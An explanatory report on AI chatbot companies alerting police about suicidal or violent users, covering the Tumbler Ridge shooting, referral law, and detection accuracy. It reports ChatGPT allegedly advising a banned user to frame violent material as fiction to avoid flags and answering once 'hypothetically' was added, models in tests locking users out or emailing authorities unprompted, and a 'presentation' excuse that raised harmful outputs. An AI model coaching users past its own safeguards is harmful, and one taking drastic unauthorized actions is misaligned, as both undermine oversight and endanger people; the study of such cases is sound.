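Over several days in June 2025, an 18-year-old named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI banned the account. The company later said the account had not met its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

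Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, recounts what Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* found in the logs. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier conversations. It then suggested presenting violent material as fiction or a hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". The chatbot refused a request about an attack on a college campus, but answered when the word "hypothetically" was added.

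On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. Van Rootselaar's last exchanges with ChatGPT were that same day and were about the times when school shootings happen. OpenAI has not answered Follman's question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

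OpenAI has since changed its referral procedure and says it would report the first account to police if it found that account today. The company also says it has become better at detecting banned users who return. The shooting has also led to lawsuits.

A call to police in June 2025 might have saved eight people. But the Royal Canadian Mounted Police said that officers had already been to the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. A referral might have given police information they lacked, or it might have led only to one more visit. Reviewers also have to decide without knowing who will act. They read many violent fantasies, and nearly all of the people who write them will never hurt anyone.

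The case is also hard to classify as either suicide or violence, a distinction on which OpenAI's policy depends. Van Rootselaar had uploaded images of self-harm alongside images of violence toward others. A reviewer could have referred the account to the police only by treating it as a threat rather than a suicide case.

### The 200 referrals and the arrest in Brazil

OpenAI announced that it made more than 200 police referrals over violence in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. An estimated 1.35 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the company referred one in a thousand of them to police, it would make 1,350 referrals a week, nearly 90 times as many as it made over violence. A suicide policy modeled on the violence policy would therefore need a far larger staff or a much stricter threshold.

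OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but the total alone doesn't show how often they do. The company cited two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Brazilian case. Over two months, the 36-year-old farmer allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

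Counting back 54 days from August 13 puts the start of his detention around June 20. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so this case wasn't among the 200 from the third quarter.

The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a sentence about killing someone or wanting to die reads differently if the chatbot had just proposed a story. Going through two governments is also far too slow to prevent a suicide. It may work against a plan that takes shape over two months, but someone who has swallowed pills needs an ambulance within the hour.

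Police who already fear for someone's life can also ask a company for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. These are separate from the referrals because the authorities initiated them.

### What other companies do

None of OpenAI's main competitors has described an equivalent of Trusted Contact for adults in the policies below. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) describes software that looks for signs that a user of its chatbot, Claude, may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. If it finds them, a banner offers helplines for the user's country, and the user decides whether to call. Claude is for adults only, so Anthropic has no parental alerts.

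Google has relied on a similar approach for its chatbot, Gemini. In April 2026 it announced a simpler panel that lets a user in crisis call, text or chat with a crisis line in one step and stays available for the rest of the conversation. Google's general policy on government requests goes further, allowing the company to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Suicide prevention is one of the policy's examples. The policy covers all of Google's services and doesn't mean that anyone is reading Gemini conversations to find such cases.

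Meta, Facebook's parent company, has the longest experience of contacting emergency services. In February 2026 it announced that Instagram would alert parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager repeatedly searched for terms linked to suicide or self-harm in a short time. It was also developing similar alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI. Waiting for repeated searches should reduce false alarms but will miss a teenager who searches once and then acts.

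In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats with them. Parents can get a weekly summary of how long their teenager spends on the service and with which characters, but it doesn't include what the teenager writes. The ban removes the riskiest conversations without alerts or police involvement, but it can't help a teenager who turns to another chatbot or gives a false age.

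### Models that contacted the authorities in tests

All of these companies let the user or staff decide whether to contact someone. In tests, however, some models have tried to alert the authorities without being asked. The best-known case is in Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model access to email and a computer's command line, told it to take initiative and let it find evidence of serious wrongdoing. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or writing to journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario it emailed the US drug regulator about faked clinical trial results.

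The fraud in that scenario was at least clear from the documents. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, an earlier Claude model got into difficulties and wrongly concluded that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging its usual $2 daily fee, the model mistook this for a cybercrime, grew more certain with each charge, and tried to report it to the FBI.

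*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that some model families made such reports far more often than others. Models reported more often when their instructions nudged them to act morally, and less often when their tasks were more complicated. Behavior this variable is a poor basis for an emergency service, because a suicidal user's chance of getting an ambulance shouldn't depend on how a developer worded the instructions.

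These tests concerned fraud and other misconduct, so they can't show how a model would treat a user who had taken an overdose. An ordinary chatbot can't phone or email anyone unless its maker connects it to a tool that can. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have told their models not to act as informers. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorized reports to outsiders for now because Claude's judgment isn't good enough. It also requires Claude to point users to emergency services whenever a life is at risk, which leaves the user to make the call.

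## What the law permits and requires

American law lets a company alert the authorities when a user's life is in danger. The main chatbot statutes don't require it to, and courts haven't yet decided whether older law does. Police who receive an alert can knock on the user's door without meeting any legal test, but they need good reason to enter uninvited.

### When a company may tell someone

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, restricts what email, messaging and storage companies can reveal about their users. Its emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), allows these companies to disclose messages "to a governmental entity" but does not require them to. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so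 the exception covers suicide as well as violence.

Good faith is a lenient test. The version Congress passed in 2001 required a provider to believe "reasonably" that the danger was "immediate", but a 2002 amendment dropped both conditions. So a company that honestly mistakes song lyrics for a suicide plan is probably protected, even if a more careful reviewer would have recognized the song.

The exception is much stricter about who can receive the messages. A police department or county 911 center qualifies, but the user's sister and a charity's crisis line don't. The U.S. Code (2010) lets a company give account records, such as a name, to people outside government. But the Act treats any information about a message's meaning as part of its contents, so even "your brother has been writing about suicide" probably counts. Sharing that requires consent, which OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature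 obtains in advance. If the user at two in the morning hasn't named a contact, the Act makes it easier for OpenAI to call the police than to call his sister.

The Act's definition of a governmental entity also covers only American agencies. This may be why OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer in Brazil instead of going directly to Brazilian police.

It is uncertain whether the Act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind, whereas a ChatGPT user is writing to the company's own software. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She was deciding whether to unseal chat logs, and a fuller argument might persuade another court. If the Act doesn't apply,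 OpenAI is freer to alert a relative or a crisis line, limited mainly by state privacy law and its own promises to users.

European data protection law requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. One ground, in Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is that the use is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", essentially their life. But messages about suicide reveal information about a person's health, and Article 9 protects health data more strictly. Vital interests justify sharing such data only when the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent".

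Someone who has passed out after an overdose clearly meets that condition. A user who is awake, typing and refusing help may not, unless the crisis has taken away their capacity to decide. 988 makes a similar argument for overriding a refusal. A company could look for another ground in national law. Britain, for example, allows some data sharing without consent to protect children and adults at risk. The GDPR also covers scanning messages for danger, so a company needs a legal ground before it starts scanning.

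Canada's federal privacy law gives companies more choice about whom to inform than the American exception does. A company can share information with anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. It must then notify the person whose information it shared, in writing and without delay. The American exception doesn't require this notice, so a user may never learn who sent the police.

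### The Tarasoff duty

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

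The parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient sued in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). The California Supreme Court held that people ordinarily have no duty to control what others do or to warn those in danger, but that special relationships, including the one between therapist and patient, are an exception. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police.

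An AI company does not fit this rule easily. It has no license to practice therapy, and its staff have never met the user. But some users treat ChatGPT as a therapist, and OpenAI's trained reviewers judge how dangerous a user is. Making that kind of judgment is part of what made the psychologist responsible. The requirement of an identifiable victim could be just as hard to meet, because a user who describes shooting people may not say who they are.

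When the only person in danger is the user, California precedent gives companies more protection. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a woman who had killed herself argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. The appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide, because the therapist's duty to break a confidence applied only to danger to others. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. A chatbot company could argue that it resembles the church counselors more than the psychiatrist.

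Neither ruling protects a company whose product makes a user more suicidal, so families can sue over what the chatbot said without raising the question of whether anyone should have called for help. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counts the Tumbler Ridge cases among a much wider set of claims. Tech Justice Law (2026) has since announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

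Some families sue over both what a chatbot said and its maker's failure to intervene. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. If a court accepted the failure to intervene as a separate ground for liability, it would come close to creating a duty to act on suicide alerts.

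### British Columbia's suit against OpenAI

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California federal court on September 21, 2026. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), the province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" at Tumbler Ridge. The province and the local school board, which joined the suit, want OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school.

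*B.C. sues OpenAI*, by a security consultant (Sharma, 2026), lists the eight claims in British Columbia's complaint against OpenAI. The first, negligent failure to warn law enforcement, relies on *Tarasoff*. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling police, but that the company's leaders refused. If the province proves this, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The province would still have to establish that a chatbot company owes the same kind of duty as a therapist.

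Another claim, negligent undertaking, is that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. This claim doesn't depend on any resemblance to therapy. It could also apply to suicide cases, because Altman has promised to contact the authorities about some suicidal teenagers whose parents can't be found. A company that had promised only to display a helpline would face less liability, so the law could discourage companies from promising more.

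OpenAI first responded to the families' similar suits by arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses are and whose law and institutions are at issue, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In November it asked the judge to throw the suits out, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. That argument could help against claims about what ChatGPT wrote, but it seems less relevant to OpenAI managers' decision not to phone the police.

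OpenAI has denied a duty to warn more directly in another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Altman had written to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police, but an apology doesn't establish a legal duty.

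On December 3, Judge Corley ordered that the Tumbler Ridge chat logs be made public on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The order doesn't address whether OpenAI should have called anyone. The logs may show whether chats on the first account pointed to a particular victim, which would matter under *Tarasoff*.

Canadian authorities have also tried to obtain records directly. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The provincial privacy commissioner then ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). Such orders can force a company to reveal, after a death, what it knew, but they do not create a duty to report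 it beforehand.

### What the chatbot statutes require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer-service bots are exempt. An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The operator must publish the protocol, and from July 2027 it must report each year how many referrals it made. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

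New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers AI companions designed to simulate an ongoing human relationship. Operators of these companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and, on detecting them, refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law requires an operator to contact police, a relative or anyone else. Both set a minimum that a company can exceed, but reliably showing the 988 number meets the central requirement. If ChatGPT recommended 988 to the user at two in the morning and he closed the window, OpenAI would have done what these provisions require. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also focus on detection and referral.

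Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly inform the police or other authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services. It is less clear whether private chatbot conversations count as hosted content. Attempting suicide is not a crime in EU countries, so a user who endangers only themselves would not trigger the duty.

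Canada may go further. When British Columbia sued, its attorney general said she had proposed changes to the federal Criminal Code to ensure "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". It is unclear from that phrase whether managers could be prosecuted for failing to report a user or only for what their chatbot said. Managers would find a criminal penalty for failing to report much harder to ignore than a civil suit that the company could settle.

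### What police may do with an alert

In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously on when officers can enter the home of someone who may be suicidal. William Case had told his ex-girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself and would leave a note. She heard a click like a gun being cocked, then a pop, then nothing. She called 911 and drove to his house.

Officers knocked and shouted through an open window, but nobody answered. Inside they could see an empty holster and a notepad with writing on it. They knew that Case had threatened suicide before and had once seemed to try to provoke police into shooting him. After about 40 minutes they went in with rifles and a shield. Case was hiding in a bedroom closet. He threw back the closet curtain while holding a dark object, and an officer shot him in the abdomen. He survived, and a jury convicted him of assaulting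 an officer.

Case argued that the officers needed either a warrant or probable cause, the standard police usually have to meet when investigating a crime. The Court held that police need neither when they have "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that a person in the home is badly hurt or soon will be. It also rejected the looser test Montana's courts had used, which resembled the suspicion standard for stopping someone on the street. The Court declined to say how likely the emergency must be. It found the entry lawful based on everything the officers knew, including what they saw through the windows.

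A chatbot alert would rarely give officers as much evidence. The alert about the user at two in the morning would describe a plan and means within reach, but no time, no gunshot and perhaps no reliable address. If he had stopped replying, that would be weaker evidence of danger than the silence on Case's phone, because people often close chat windows. The alert alone probably couldn't justify forcing the door. A court might well accept forced entry if he had written that he had just swallowed a bottle of pills, and then nobody answered when officers knocked.

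In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), the Supreme Court held that police have no general license to enter homes to look after people. But an AI system's alert can bring police to a house even if it doesn't justify entry. Officers can knock and ask to come in, and what they find may give them the evidence to justify entry. Courts usually apply the limits on entry months after the visit, when someone challenges a conviction or sues.

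Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the decision but warned that police can make a suicidal crisis more dangerous. She cited a count of 178 people killed over two years by police who had been called to help them. That is about 89 a year, close to the lower estimate of 90. She wrote that officers might do better to talk from a distance or by phone, or to bring in relatives or mental-health workers.

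One of her examples, *Bailey v. Kennedy* (2003), began with only a neighbor's report of a possible suicide. The man told officers he wasn't suicidal and asked them to leave, but they eventually kicked and struck him. A federal appeals court held that the report and what the officers saw did not give them probable cause to detain him for a psychiatric evaluation. *Case* concerned entry rather than detention, so an alert that helps justify entering a home may still not justify an involuntary hold.

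Justice Neil Gorsuch traced the emergency rule to a common-law right to enter someone's property to prevent serious harm. In the version he quoted, that right doesn't apply if the rescuer knows the person doesn't want the help. The Court's opinion includes no such exception, so a suicidal person's refusal doesn't necessarily keep police out.

In England and Wales, police can enter a home without a warrant to save "life or limb", and courts have held that general concern for someone's welfare isn't enough. Police usually need a magistrate's warrant to take a person from a private home for a mental health assessment. Under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, many forces also decline welfare checks unless there is an immediate risk to life or of serious harm, so an alert to police may not lead to a visit.

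### How liability could lead to too many reports

If courts make companies pay for staying silent but not for false alarms, companies have a financial reason to report far too often. Suppose losing a suit over a death costs a company $10 million, while reporting a user costs $500 in staff time and protects it completely. The company then saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of dying is above 1 in 20,000. These figures are invented, but the real ones are probably lopsided in the same direction, because the good-faith test makes it hard to sue over a mistaken report.

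About one American dies by suicide each year for every 116 who plan or attempt it. If those deaths are spread evenly over the year, the average risk for this group is very roughly 1 in 6,000 in any week. A company with a threshold of 1 in 20,000 would therefore report everyone who described a plan. If it also had to pay for the injuries, hospital bills and distress that its reports caused, and these averaged $20,000, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 500, and it would report only people whose weekly risk was at least 12 times the group's average.

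Child-abuse reporting shows how many reports a legal duty can produce. American law fines online companies that fail to report child sexual abuse material they know about, and largely protects those that report it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. This material is illegal and usually easier to recognize than suicidal intent, so most of the reports may be justified. But researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police were struggling to identify urgent cases, partly because many companies submitted low-quality reports.

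A duty to warn might also make people less willing to confide. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they required therapists to warn of threats, and estimated that the laws raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate seems very large for a change that directly affected only people in therapy, so other differences between the states may explain part of it.

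Supporters of a duty can reply that negligence law requires reasonable care, not a report about every alarming message. *Tarasoff* left therapists free to choose how to protect a victim. A court could likewise decide that a company acted reasonably by connecting a suicidal user to a counselor, even if it never called police. British Columbia's complaint also alleges that trained staff had already recommended a report in that case. A duty limited to such cases would cover far fewer people than one triggered by every software flag.

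Limiting a company's liability to what its reviewers conclude would let it reduce its risk by employing fewer reviewers or telling them to write less down. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a minimum standard of review and protecting companies that meet it from liability, whether or not they report the user. They could also make companies liable for reports that a careful reviewer would not have sent, though the US Congress might first have to tighten the good-faith test.

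## How well software recognizes imminent danger

An alert system has to detect that someone is talking about suicide and predict whether that person will act within hours, two tasks that people often confuse. Detection depends on understanding language, and current software is fairly good at it, but nobody has shown that software or clinicians can predict a suicide attempt hours ahead with much accuracy. The user at two in the morning is easy to detect because he has written that he has a plan and the means, but it is much harder to predict whether he will act tonight.

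### Detecting talk of suicide

The most informative test of detection used real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Ash is trained to offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier shows a helpline banner if it finds signs of suicide risk or self-harm in a user's messages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) checked how often these safeguards failed. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot. The researchers had a language model judge each of 20,000 conversations four times, using only conversations from users who had agreed to share data. Psychologists then read the conversations that the model had flagged but the classifier had not.

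The psychologists confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The judge and the classifier both flagged another 456 conversations, so even if all of those were real cases, the classifier missed about 15% of the real cases the judge found. The chatbot still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

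Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had rated them. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, plus five harmless conversations. Its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flagged) was 100%, its specificity (the share of harmless conversations it did not flag) was 99.2%, and its positive predictive value (the share of its flags that were correct) was 54.5%. With only six real cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. On a general-purpose chatbot, where fewer people talk about suicide, a larger share of the judge's alerts would be false. If 0.15% of conversations were real cases instead of 1%, about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

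OpenAI has published less about its detection errors. In October 2025, it tested ChatGPT on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. But this test measured ChatGPT's replies, not the accuracy of the monitoring software that selects conversations for reviewers. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it gave no rates for false positives or missed conversations.

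A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, shows why replies and alerts need separate tests. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote seven scenarios about patients with suicidal thoughts, each in one version with lab results and vital signs and one without. In January 2026 they submitted each of the 14 vignettes 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and gender. The service was running on GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since superseded. The service's crisis banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, all from 4 of the 14 vignettes.

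The banner was a poor guide to danger. In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient had been thinking about taking a lot of pills, according to Medical Brief. The banner appeared all 16 times when the patient described only symptoms, but never when the researchers added lab results. The written advice was much better. Across this scenario and 11 others of similar urgency, only 2 of 384 answers suggested waiting too long for care. The model could evidently recognize an urgent case even when the banner failed to appear. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use, and few people do disclose suicidal thoughts alongside a table of lab results.

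Smaller companies' products did badly in a different kind of test. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025), in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, sent 29 chatbots a standard series of messages that suggested rising suicide risk. None gave an adequate response, 15 met a looser standard, and 14 were inadequate. Wojciech Pichowicz told Science in Poland that the most common error was giving a wrong emergency number, so a chatbot could recognize the danger and still fail. Many apps gave American numbers if the user had not named a country, and just over half gave the right local number once the user had. Emily Haroz, a suicide researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Scienceline that the test may not represent what people actually write.

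Newer general-purpose models seem safer. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when the danger is apparent only from context. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected this by changing their instructions in its Claude app.

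### What causes false and missed alerts

Fiction can lead software to miss real danger or to flag people who are safe. Transluce found that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related stories and farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. But a system that treated every such story as evidence of suicidal intent would flag novelists and students. Their stories may be identical to those of someone in danger, so the software has to rely on what else the user has said.

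Jokes and dark idioms cause similar trouble. Someone who writes "I want to die" after calling their boss "Mom" is probably embarrassed. A program that only matches words would flag the message, while a language model that reads the surrounding messages is more likely to interpret it correctly. But some people joke about suicide because they are considering it. Anthropic says that users' intentions are often genuinely ambiguous, so a better model would still make some errors.

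Software may also work less well for people whose language differs from its training data, so an error rate measured on American English may not hold for users in Lagos or Manila. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai et al., 2024) compared Facebook posts by Black and white Americans. Frequent use of "I" was associated with depression in white participants but not in Black participants, and models predicted depression less accurately for Black participants even when trained only on their posts. That study covered depression and race rather than suicide and dialect, so it is only indirect evidence. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul et al., 2026) reviewed 11 studies of chatbots and suicide and found that none had tested performance across cultures.

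Some users describe their risk in a private code. One Ash user told the chatbot which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and which colors stood for levels of risk. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed the code, but the chatbot recognized it and offered crisis resources.

Danger is hard to recognize in long conversations because a harmless-looking question can become alarming given something the user said hours earlier. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The two tests were not equally hard, so length may explain only part of the gap.

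Signs of danger may also be spread across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases, its updates improved safe responses by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes, which could make a later harmless chat look dangerous.

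Users can also lie to avoid attention. Stamatis and colleagues gave several models harmful requests about suicide and self-harm, then added the sentence "This is for a presentation." Harmful responses from Kimi K2 rose from 12.7% to 58.1%, while those from GPT-5.2 fell from 29% to 23%. The researchers tested the models without the safeguards a finished product would have, and they did not test whether an alert would have gone out. Still, the results suggest that a simple excuse can mislead some models.

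Some users may falsely claim to be in danger. Someone might invent an overdose to see what the chatbot does, or use another person's account to send police to that person's home, which is called swatting when done through a false 911 report. A false message can match a true one word for word, so better language understanding won't help software tell them apart.

### Predicting who will act

The best summary of the evidence on prediction, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), is discouraging. It combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the algorithms used health records, insurance claims or national registries.

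| Outcome predicted, in studies that followed groups of people | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in a hospital | 46% | 95% | 17% |

Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of algorithms meant to predict suicide and self-harm. The algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm or kill themselves, and most of the people they flagged did neither. In studies that instead compared known self-harm cases with selected controls, the algorithms identified 82% of the cases, but that design tends to exaggerate accuracy. The reviewers rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias. They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing which patients get intensive treatment.

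In one study in the review, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over 90 days. Such scores could help a clinic decide whom to phone first, but they are much less useful for deciding where to send police, because nearly everyone in the top 5% will go those 90 days without an attempt.

Emergency alerts also need a much shorter forecast than these algorithms make. The shortest forecast in the review covered 30 days, and in 15 of the studies it covered more than a year. An event is rarer over a shorter period, so an alert is less likely to be correct. For example, about 6.5% of people harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks.

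Suicidal thoughts can change within hours. In *Examination of real-time fluctuations in suicidal ideation and its risk factors* (Kleiman et al., 2017), two groups of adults rated their suicidal thoughts several times a day. One group had attempted suicide in the past year, and the other was in a psychiatric hospital. More than a quarter of the ratings differed substantially from the one a few hours earlier. Hopelessness and loneliness rose and fell along with suicidal thoughts but did little to predict the next change. In an Austrian study by Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009), almost half of 82 patients who had attempted suicide said they had first thought of that attempt ten minutes or less before making it. Memories of a crisis can be unreliable, but these findings suggest that a danger rating can be out of date by the time a reviewer reads it.

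Unlike health records, a chatbot can draw on what the person is writing at that moment. This might allow better short-term predictions, but tests so far have mostly compared chatbots' judgments with clinicians' opinions rather than with what happened to real people. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini underrated the danger to the veterans at highest immediate risk and overrated it for those at lowest risk. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran. In another study, researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each. All three declined to answer the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between low, medium and high risk.

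Those models are now obsolete. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent one that learned to interview patients by practicing on simulated ones. Training nearly doubled its score on a clinical checklist, but it still underestimated acute safety risks in 12.9% of the cases designed to be difficult. It also left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews, and for the user at two in the morning, the critical question is when he intends to act.

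### How rarity makes alerts wrong

Even a detector far better than the algorithms in the review would mostly raise false alarms. To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose 1,000,000 users disclose suicidal intent in a week, and 1 in 1,000 of them attempts suicide within a day of writing. Suppose also that a detector for those 1,000 people has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

1. Of the 1,000 people who attempt suicide, the detector flags 800 and misses 200.
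2. Of the other 999,000, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,990 people.
3. It therefore raises 10,790 alerts, of which 800, or 7.4%, are correct.

If police visited everyone flagged, they would visit more than 12 people who were not about to attempt suicide for every one who was. Many of the 9,990 people who were not about to make an attempt would still be in distress and might welcome a call from a counselor.

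The result depends heavily on how common attempts are in the group and how good the detector is. The weaker detector in this table is close to what Spittal and colleagues found:

| Share who attempt within a day | Correct alerts with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity | Correct alerts with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 1.0% |
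| 1 in 100 | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 89.9% | 52.6% |

When someone says that an attempt is already under way, the company has to judge whether that statement is true rather than predict what the person will do later. Suppose half of the users who write that they have just taken an overdose are telling the truth. If the company raised an alert for every such message, 50% of its alerts would be correct. If only one in five were telling the truth, 20% would be correct, which is still nearly three times the share in the first example.

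Despite its 99% specificity, the detector would wrongly flag far more than 1% of the false claims in this group, because a false claim of an overdose can look just like a true one. Its specificity therefore doesn't show that nearly all the alerts would be right. Alerting only on announced attempts would also miss everyone who says nothing after they begin. Still, if the user at two in the morning wrote that he had just swallowed the pills, an alert about him would be much more likely to be right than one a minute earlier.

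### What human reviewers add

Human reviewers can correct many of the software's mistakes about what a conversation means. In the Ash study, psychologists read 344 conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of them. The psychologists agreed with each other 97% of the time.

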